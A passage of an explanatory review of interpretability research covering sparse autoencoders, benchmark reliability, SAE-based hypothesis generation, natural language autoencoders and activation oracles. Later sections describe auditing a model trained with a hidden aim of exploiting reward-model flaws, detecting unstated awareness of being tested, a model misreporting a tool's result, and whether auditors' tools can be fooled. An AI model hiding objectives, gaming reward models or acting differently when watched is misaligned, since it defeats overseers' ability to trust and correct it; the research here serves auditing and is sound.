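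These figures are not estimates for real language models. The number of active features was 20 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7 per cent in the paper's main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, so the features interfered with one another more. TopK's near-perfect result shows that recovery was at least possible when all features were equally common. The experiment does prove that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

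In the second test, which used real language models, the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
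- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They trained these on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features each, and scored them in four ways. The first two were the share of variation explained and interpretability, measured by automated interpretation. For probing, a classifier had to detect a concept using a single feature. For causal editing, the researchers might replace some features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features were:

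| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The frozen encoder was much less interpretable overall, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. The paper's explanation for the good probing scores is that, with tens of thousands of features in the dictionary, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

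The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. Across two models and several layers and designs, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at probing in 21 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. The gap in probing grew when the classifier could use five features, with the trained SAE scoring 0.85, the frozen decoder 0.80 and the soft-frozen one 0.72.

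The soft-frozen decoder, which came closest overall, is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with a real feature, and the encoder is free to learn. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, the variation explained fell to 0.69 and causal editing to 0.68. Those scores are still high for directions that have barely moved, so the warning about the metrics stands. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

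Some applications pass this kind of control. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that a random dictionary with about as many active features on average could not account for the SAE's results, even when the researchers gave rare features the same extra weight.

### What benchmark scores can show

Many of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin examined six of its metrics. Chanin scored the same SAE five times to see how much the results varied by chance, tracked scores as SAEs trained, and, for the metrics that allowed it, checked scores against the correct answers on artificial data.

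Two metrics did badly. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures whether switching off a few SAE features removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off the features for one class damages the classifier for that class while sparing the others. When the tests switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training had made them worse. With 50 features, targeted probe perturbation averaged only 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by about 0.083 to be reliably distinguished.

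The other metrics were better at comparing very different SAEs than similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each random start. The most reliable metric was a form of probing that uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so the weakness of the other metrics is no reason to dismiss that study's negative result.

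A small lead on SAEBench is therefore weak evidence that one SAE is better, and a poor score on either of the two failed metrics is weak evidence that an SAE is bad. The same caution applies to the near-ties with partly random SAEs. Chanin estimated that scores from two single runs of ordinary one-feature probing must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The trained SAE led the frozen-decoder SAE by 0.029, so the test may be too imprecise to show a real advantage.

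Averages can also hide the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features accounting for the most activation were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. The ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input in the median SAE, and over 30 per cent in some. Google DeepMind's team had given a similar warning in March 2025.

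*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October survey of 138 studies, interprets the negative results narrowly. It treats the random-model experiment as evidence that some metrics can fail to distinguish learned computation from structure present before training. It also separates recovering the right features from describing them, showing that the model uses them, and doing something useful with them. Success at one doesn't establish the others. For example, a feature that reappears in every run may still have the wrong description.

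An edit can have the predicted effect without showing how the model normally produces its answer. The survey cites Makelov and colleagues, who edited a model along a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a route that the model had not been using. By the survey's standards, an edit with the predicted effect, such as turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is moderate evidence that a feature plays a role in the model's computation. Stronger evidence also requires controls for reconstruction error and alternative routes.

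### The theory of atomic features

The instability might mean that models have no definite set of features, or only that current SAEs are too small to hold them all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for the second explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. All three had also worked on the position paper that recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts.

They start from the usual working assumption behind SAEs, but in an exact form:

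$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $z_i(x)$ is its strength on the text *x*, and at most *K* of the *M* strengths are above zero. The directions must also differ enough that the vector determines the strengths. Peng and colleagues proved that this description is unique in a strong sense if the texts cover enough combinations of features. No other exact description can use fewer than *K* features per text, and one with a smaller dictionary must use at least 2*K* on some texts. They call the features in this description atomic.

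An SAE with *m* features, where *m* is smaller than *M*, can't hold them all. The recovery principle says which ones it will find. If the atomic features are numbered from most to least common and $p_i$ is the probability that feature *i* is active, a good SAE recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all the features beyond the first *m*, and *C* is a constant. An SAE that blurred or omitted a very common feature would make more errors than an SAE of its size has to make. As *m* grows, the sum shrinks and rarer features meet the condition. Small SAEs should therefore find the most common atomic features, and larger ones should keep those and add others.

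To test this, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on vectors from two models and 90 million texts. They counted two directions as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many features in a small SAE reappear in every larger one | About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes |
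| SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both | 26 to 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for PCA |
| Large enough SAEs recover both broad features and their narrower parts | Average recovery of word beginnings, places and species was best with 65,536 or 131,072 features |

If the third prediction is right, a broad feature lost to splitting or absorption should eventually return. In the smallest SAE for Google's Gemini embedding model, one feature caught at least 88 per cent of the test words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the closest equivalent still caught all the "ah" words but only 24 to 39 per cent of each other group, because narrower features had replaced it for most of those words. With 131,072 features, a feature for "a" again caught at least 93 per cent of every group, and the narrower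 beginnings also had their own features.

The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. Too strict a limit on active features may therefore cause much of the splitting. This result is more hopeful than that of the earlier absorption study, in which changing the size and sparsity of SAEs did not solve the problem.

All these tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for tasks such as search. An auditor's SAE usually processes the activations inside a chatbot, token by token, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing that kind of activation next. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger SAEs trained on Pythia agreed less across random starts. Their test and Peng's measure different things, since a larger SAE could keep the common features and still add many unstable ones.

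The mathematical guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the *i*th feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the principle guarantees only about √*m* features, up to a constant factor, although simulations recovered a much larger share. The guarantee also holds only if training comes close to the best possible reconstruction. In the artificial test from February, the SAEs had room for all 3,200 true features, enough for a far better reconstruction, but training failed to find most of them.

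Some of the matches could still reflect patterns in language that even a random network would pass on, rather than anything the model learned, and PCA doesn't control for that. Gerasimov's random GPT-2 is a better control, and its lack of stable features supports Peng's side. For now, the evidence that features reflect real structure in the model is good for many common features but much weaker for rare ones.

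### Auditors and biologists

The features an auditor needs may be rare ones. A model might represent a plan to deceive its developers in only a handful of situations, and SAEs are most likely to miss features that seldom fire. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction. That would make an auditor's list of features more trustworthy but not more complete, since the method discards features that only one run found. Searching the features from every run would reveal more, but even nine SAEs had not found them all.

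Instability matters less to a biologist who wants to check one feature. If the feature points to a possible binding site and an experiment confirms the site, the result holds whether or not another SAE would have found the same feature. The biologist still needs a random control before crediting the SAE, because the best of thousands of features may match a database entry by luck. InterPLM ran one such control by shuffling the protein model's weights. Another would be to train an SAE with a frozen decoder on the intact model. If that SAE matched nearly as many entries as a normally trained one, most of the matches would be due to the protein model rather than to the directions the SAE learned.

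## Do they find what nobody thought to look for?

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as a source of hypotheses that researchers can check by other means. They argue that SAEs have disappointed on tasks where the researcher names the concept beforehand but succeeded on tasks where the goal is to find the concept. The same five researchers had developed the method they use as their main example of success, so they had a stake in the conclusion.

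### Known and unknown concepts

The argument starts with what a researcher has to supply. Someone who trains a probe or steers a model chooses a concept at the outset. Someone who asks why certain headlines attract more clicks has no concept until the end. The position paper sorts the best-known results accordingly:

| Concept known beforehand: negative results | Concept unknown beforehand: positive results |
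|---|---|
| **Detection.** Is this the name of a basketball player? Is this place in New York City? | **Hypothesis generation.** Which concepts predict clicks on headlines? Which predict a speaker's party in Congress? |
| **Steering.** Make the answer more flattering. Make it discuss the Golden Gate Bridge. | **Explaining a model.** What does it represent after writing the first line of a poem? What does it represent while adding two numbers? |

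The failed attempt to remove knowledge of biological weapons also belongs on the left. A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher couldn't have said in advance that it was the answer, even if the concept is a familiar one, such as surprise.

Peng and colleagues explain that in the left column, SAEs compete with probes that have access to more of the activation, and with prompts to models trained to follow instructions. In the right column, those rivals can't be used, because they need a concept to start from. An SAE supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative. In one of the paper's examples, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a relative of the SAE to study a model writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it ended with that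 word. A feature that responded to every animal would not have shown whether the model had already planned its rhyme.

Once an SAE feature has led a researcher to suspect that surprise explains clicks, people or a language model can mark the headlines that express surprise, and the researcher no longer needs the feature. A feature that misses half of those headlines may therefore still lead to the right hypothesis, though it would be useless as a detector. Marking the headlines protects against false leads, but it doesn't help find hypotheses for which the SAE has no feature.

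### How HypotheSAEs works

The main example is HypotheSAEs, a method introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It takes a large set of texts with known outcomes, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings, and proposes concepts that predict those outcomes.

Movva and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand features on embeddings of the texts, each a vector of 1,536 numbers, without using the outcomes. They then selected features with Lasso, a form of regression that gives most features a weight of exactly zero. For a numerical outcome, it minimises

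$$\frac{1}{N}\|y - Z\theta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here *N* is the number of texts, *y* holds their outcomes, *Z* holds the strength of every feature on every text, and θ holds the weights. A larger λ leaves fewer features with nonzero weights, so the researchers adjusted λ until exactly 20 remained.

GPT-4o then named each feature. It read ten texts that activated the feature strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and proposed a concept present in the first group and absent from the second. It made three attempts, and the researchers kept the name that best predicted the feature's activity on a sample of 200 texts. The smaller GPT-4o-mini then marked which of the 20 concepts appeared in each text held out from the earlier steps. The researchers ran a new regression on all 20 concepts to see which still predicted the outcome. To correct for running 20 tests, they counted a concept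 as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.05/20, or 0.0025.

The researchers also proved that a good name for a predictive feature must itself be predictive. They measured predictiveness as the difference *S* between the average outcome of texts that have the concept, or activate the feature, and of texts that don't. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$S_{\text{concept}} \ \ge\ S_{\text{feature}} - \frac{1-\min(P,R)}{q}$$

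where *P* and *R* are the name's precision and recall. The value of *q* is close to 1 when both the concept and the feature are rare. If a feature's *S* is 0.25 and the name's precision and recall are both 0.9, the concept's *S* must be at least about 0.15. In practice the guarantee is weak. The names had an average F1 of 0.84, and a name with precision and recall at that level could lose 0.16, as much as the whole effect of most headline concepts. The evidence for a hypothesis therefore has to come from the held-out test.

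### Headlines and speeches

The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that had shown readers randomly chosen headlines for the same article and recorded the clicks. The task was to explain which of two headlines did better, using 8,800 pairs for training and 4,400 for the final test. The speeches came from the US Congress of 2005–07, with 114,000 for training and 12,000 for the test, and the outcome was the speaker's party. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset:

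| Method | How it works | Headlines: significant | Headlines: AUROC | Speeches: significant | Speeches: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | Selects and names SAE features | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.70 |
| BERTopic | Groups similar texts into topics | 1 | 0.62 | 10 | 0.64 |
| NLParam | Trains a small network to predict the outcome, then names its neurons | 5 | 0.66 | 8 | 0.65 |
| HypoGeniC | Shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses | 3 | 0.65 | 5 | 0.68 |

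Headlines that mentioned surprise or embarrassment tended to do better, and those that asked the reader a question tended to do worse. In Congress, criticizing tax breaks for the wealthy suggested that a speaker was a Democrat, while talking about illegal immigration suggested a Republican. The congressional patterns would surprise few observers of American politics, but the method found them without being told what to look for. Analyzing the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about ten hours and $11 for HypoGeniC and 15 hours and $70 for NLParam.

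The comparison with HypoGeniC was somewhat uneven because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o. To limit costs, the researchers also gave HypoGeniC and NLParam at most 20,000 training texts, which still covered all the headlines.

At their reviewers' suggestion, Movva and colleagues ran a more revealing control, replacing the SAE's features with raw entries of the embedding, PCA components, or the neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome. Across the headlines, speeches and a set of restaurant reviews, the SAE version produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the best alternative produced 30. The hypotheses' average predictive score was almost the same, at 0.72 for the SAE and 0.71 for the alternative, but the SAE provided a wider range of distinct concepts with more accurate names. This control does for discovery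 what comparing an SAE probe with a probe on raw activations does for probing, and here the SAE clearly helped.

Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses about headlines and speeches. They found 23 of the SAE's 30 both helpful and interpretable, compared with 7 of BERTopic's 11.

To test for novelty, Movva and colleagues added their findings to those of earlier studies. Five hypotheses from a previous project on the same headlines predicted clicks with an AUROC of 0.59, and adding the SAE's 15 raised this to 0.70. All 15 remained significant alongside the earlier ones, which is better evidence of novelty than the higher AUROC, since any 15 reasonable additions might have raised it. For the speeches, a well-known study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Of 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run, 28 still helped predict the speaker's party after the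 regression accounted for those phrases.

### A misleading result from Congress

Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was one of the strongest signs of a Republican speaker. The phrase passed the held-out test but has little to do with Republican ideas. They traced the link to parliamentary procedure. Members use the phrase to speed up routine business, which the majority party controls, and 95 per cent of the speeches they studied came from sessions with a Republican majority. When they tested the phrase on a session with a Democratic majority, it predicted a Democratic speaker instead.

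Movva's data could not have exposed the problem, because Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2005–07, so the held-out speeches had the same bias as the training speeches. BERTopic also linked requests for unanimous consent to Republicans, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains that the selection step in HypotheSAEs works with any statistical model, so researchers who suspect such a problem can account for other variables, such as which party is in control. But someone has to think of the variable, and the data have to include more than one value of it.

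Sengupta's team found the problem with its own system, ExperiGen, in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another writes code to test them. The results of each test shape the next proposal. ExperiGen also found explanations that depend on more than the content of a single text. For example, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, the first reply succeeded 19.9 per cent of the time and later replies 9.5 per cent. HypotheSAEs would miss an effect of a reply's position because it can propose only concepts that appear within a text.

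### Later uses in social and health research

Peng and colleagues report that Movva and others applied a similar method to the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. Movva's group found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to mark down answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer checking only for expected biases could easily have missed the second pattern. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses SAE features to track changes in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, by averaging each feature's strength across each day's posts. This could reveal a new complaint before anyone knew which keywords to search for.

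In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained SAEs on a small model that predicts the next event in a patient's record, using data from outpatients and intensive care. Features in the earliest layer often responded to a single medical code, while features in a later layer typically covered about 30 codes from several clinical categories. But only 21 per cent of the features reappeared when the researchers changed the random starting point, and they advised readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

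### Does the distinction hold up?

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the results it explains, so its fit to those results is weak evidence for it. But the idea wasn't entirely new. Nanda had said in March 2025 that finding "unknown unknowns" was the early hope for SAEs that still looked promising. By August, Smith and Nanda had supervised a project on using SAEs to explore data, described in *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* (2025). In its December essay, the Google DeepMind team drew nearly the same distinction as the position paper. Their agreement is some evidence for the distinction, because the team had good reason to be sceptical of SAEs, but both groups were looking at much the same evidence.

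New results are a better test. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the full paper from the Google DeepMind-supervised project, supports the claim that SAEs are useful for discovery. The researchers ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which features of an existing SAE were active in each. To compare chatbots, they looked for features that appeared more often in one model's answers than in the others'. They found, for example, that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. The main baselines, in which a language model read the answers and described the differences, cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

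Jiang and colleagues also hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method picked up the planted combinations, while a language model given the same texts found them in only some orderings of the texts. But the researchers had limited the language model to ten suggestions per batch, while the SAE method returned a long list of pairs for a person to look through. The test shows that the planted combinations were on the SAE method's list, but not that someone who didn't already know them would have picked them out.

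Other discovery results are less favourable to SAEs. Sengupta and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o could predict outcomes when given each method's hypotheses. On the speeches, it was right 79.4 per cent of the time with ExperiGen's hypotheses, 73.9 per cent with those from HypotheSAEs and 73.7 per cent with none, so the SAE's hypotheses added almost nothing. On five smaller tasks, HypoGeniC's hypotheses also led to better predictions than the SAE's. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) scored methods by how many of a benchmark's reference hypotheses they recovered. HypotheSAEs recovered 21 per cent, and simply prompting a language model recovered 52 per cent.

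Both teams were promoting rival systems. Most of Qian's datasets also put HypotheSAEs at a disadvantage, because they had only 200 to 400 texts, far too few for an SAE to learn a rich set of concepts. Jiang's team avoided this problem by using an SAE trained on other data. Scoring methods on whether they recover reference hypotheses may also favour a language model that learned the usual answers in training. Even so, the SAE lost on discovery tasks, and the position paper gives no reason to expect that result beyond a general preference for large text collections.

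SAEs sometimes work well for known concepts too. SAeUron removed known styles from image generators better than its rivals, and Rakuten's detector looked for a known kind of personal data. Jiang's SAE features matched or beat the baselines at retrieving texts with a property chosen in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge such cases and say they aren't ruling out SAEs for known concepts. They circulated their paper in 2025 as *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*, then softened the title for the conference version by dropping everything after the comma.

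How well SAEs do seems to depend more on what the competing methods can do than on whether the concept is already known. SAEs do poorly against prompts and linear probes, which work well and take little effort when someone can name the concept. They did well with image generators partly because prompts are poor safeguards there. In early 2025 they also had an advantage in discovery, because a language model could read only a small sample of a large collection of texts and couldn't test its own ideas. Systems like ExperiGen can run those tests. SAEs still have an advantage on very large collections, because extracting a thousand features from a text takes far less computation than asking a language model a thousand questions about it.

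HypotheSAEs also needs thousands of texts with recorded outcomes, which safety auditors often lack because a new model's transcripts aren't labelled to show which answers were deceptive. Jiang's method needs only two sets of texts to compare, which auditors are more likely to have. The researchers used it to find that Tülu 3, an open language model, had learned from its training data to add "I hope it is correct" when a maths problem came in a particular format.

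### How to score a discovery

Discoveries are harder to compare than probe accuracies, because a list of them can look impressive only because nobody has counted the failures. One safeguard is to choose the candidate concepts before looking at the outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does this by taking its concepts from an SAE trained on an outside collection of texts, then formally testing many of them. The correction for chance has to cover every concept tested, including those left off the published list.

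Held-out data should also come from a different setting where possible. Testing on a random sample of speeches from the same Congress guards against chance findings, but not against patterns specific to that Congress. The test also needs to compare the method with a version without the SAE, as in Movva's control, and with a language model given the same texts and budget. Sengupta's team had data scientists review discoveries manually and reported that under 5 per cent of ExperiGen's were false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for earlier methods. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported this share rather than only the number of successes.

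A blind audit suits questions about models, where the correct answer may not be on record. The organisers plant an answer, and teams that don't know it search for it with different tools. Anthropic's hidden-objective audit worked this way, but a fairer version would give every team the same data, time and language models, vary only access to the SAE, and repeat the exercise with several hidden objectives. It would also record how many false leads each team followed. Even then, it would only test whether teams can find faults that somebody thought to plant, which may be easier to find than those a model develops by accident.

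A new experiment is the strongest test of a claim about the world. Sengupta's team worked with a consumer brand to test the hypothesis that sign-up forms do better when they are centred and have a soft shadow. Half of the site's visitors saw the old design, which brought in 3,400 sign-ups, and half saw the new one, which brought in 15,100. This was one success, from a system without an SAE, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the shadow from that of the centring.

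The Upworthy data came from experiments too, but the rival headlines usually differed in several ways at once, so the effect attributed to surprise may have had another cause. An editor could test this by writing pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they express surprise and showing each reader one at random. Running the same kind of test on equal numbers of hypotheses from an SAE and a language model, all chosen beforehand, would show which method's hypotheses are more often true.

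## Do safety teams now have better tools?

A language model can compete with an SAE at discovery by reading texts and proposing explanations. Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in sentences, and Anthropic's auditors now use such a tool. Goodfire instead argues for studying individual neurons again.

### How natural language autoencoders work

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced Anthropic's tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a passage of English instead of a list of active features.

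An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor sees only the description and computes an activation from it. If *x* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R* the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

$$\|x - R(z)\|^2$$

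A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when first used as the verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore began with a warm start, in which they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. At this stage the NLA typically explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations.

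In the main stage of training, which doesn't use the guesses, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that let the reconstructor come closest to the original. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, roughly as much as large SAEs do.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The two copies could also have developed a code hidden in ordinary sentences. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's plain meaning.

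### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Transcripts in five languages showed the same pattern. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They later found such examples in the training data, which is the kind of discovery SAE researchers had hoped for.

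NLAs also helped with the maths problem in which the model misreported its tool's result. Their descriptions suggested that the model had worked out its answer in advance, and they mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The researchers checked this account with the attribution graph, which uses SAE features, so SAEs were still useful for testing what the NLAs suggested.

A researcher can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the couplet from Lindsey's earlier study, and the NLA's description showed the same plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs as a steering vector. This made the model end on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

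The most important use for safety was detecting when the model suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description showed awareness of an evaluation. This happened in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. Steering the model towards thinking it was in a test raised the measure, and steering it the other way lowered it. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it.

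These checks support the direction of the measurements but not the exact percentages. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens did not include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that linear probes might detect the same thing.

### The auditing benchmark

A test based on Anthropic's hidden-objective audit compared NLAs and SAEs more directly. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden aim of exploiting flaws in reward models. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated it, and the researchers varied whether the agent could talk to the target, search its training data, use an SAE or use an NLA. To succeed, the agent had to show that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models; listing the habits was not enough.

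Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. But agents that could search only the pretraining text, which included the made-up documents about reward models, usually found those documents almost at once, and the NLA gave them no benefit. These agents did better than the ones with all the data, which tended to waste time searching the later stages of training.

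This was a fairer comparison than the 2025 audit because the agents differed only in their tools. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on general text that didn't include the made-up documents. In earlier Anthropic research, agents had succeeded with an SAE whose training data did include them, so whether an SAE fails at this task depends partly on its training data.

The NLA also had an advantage that no SAE has, because its two halves began as copies of the misaligned model, which had already learned the documents' contents. The verbalizer's descriptions of the documents may therefore have come from its own weights instead of the activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor looking for a secret, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

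The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained both tools just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When NLAs were trained two-thirds of the way through, as in the paper's general evaluations, their output mentioned individual biases but never the broader idea. A team auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Even with the right layer, agents without access to training data failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The benchmark also had only one hidden aim.

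### Invented content

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting themes more than details, giving more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. They found that SAE features generally supported the descriptions but were often too broad to confirm a specific claim.

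*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA is accurate on 64 per cent of claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named people and things, and 24 per cent of those about details. These figures cover claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, but nobody can check claims about the model's private reasoning that way.

The same post describes a test of whether accurate reconstruction encourages true descriptions. The researchers trained two NLAs on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. For one, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false.

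| Warm-start descriptions | Variation explained, after warm start | Variation explained, at the end | Plausible claims, after warm start | Plausible claims, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 61% | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33% | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though nearly everything it wrote was wrong. Both usually identified the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. An NLA that had learned only to describe the end of the text explained 67 per cent of the variation. The model was small and the training set was a fifth the size of Anthropic's, so a larger NLA may do better, as the Opus 4.6 figures suggest. But NLAs still have the same weakness as SAEs, because a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the explanation is right.

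*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related problem with scoring descriptions by reconstruction. The true description of an activation always scored higher than a description of a different activation. But when the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, the true description scored higher only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An auditor can use such a score to tell which activation a description belongs to, but it's a poor way to tell whether the model meant to deceive.

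Researchers have begun to reduce false claims in the descriptions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that a description has to account for a range of possible activations instead of one, which slowed the growth of false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a short final training stage in which a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones, which made checkable claims much more accurate. Using the same rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague.

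Bazzani and Mossing also tested what NLAs add to reading the text. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen nearly always did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the text, so the NLA had extracted information in the activations that Qwen couldn't readily report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and several similar tools did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. For a safety team, a strong language model reading the transcript is the baseline to beat, as prompting was for steering.

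NLAs also require a lot of computation. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An SAE or a probe needs far less computation, so it can monitor a whole training run. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA still works well on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, which at least avoids training a new NLA for each version. Anthropic has also continued its research on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes new work on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

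### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether they represent the current situation as a test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a mixture of question-answering, classification and predicting the surrounding text. In one example, a model had learned to help the user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the game and the word.

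Oracles suit an auditor who already has a suspicion. But training them requires questions with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can also score well by using the activation to reconstruct the nearby text and answering from that text, without learning anything about the model's reasoning.

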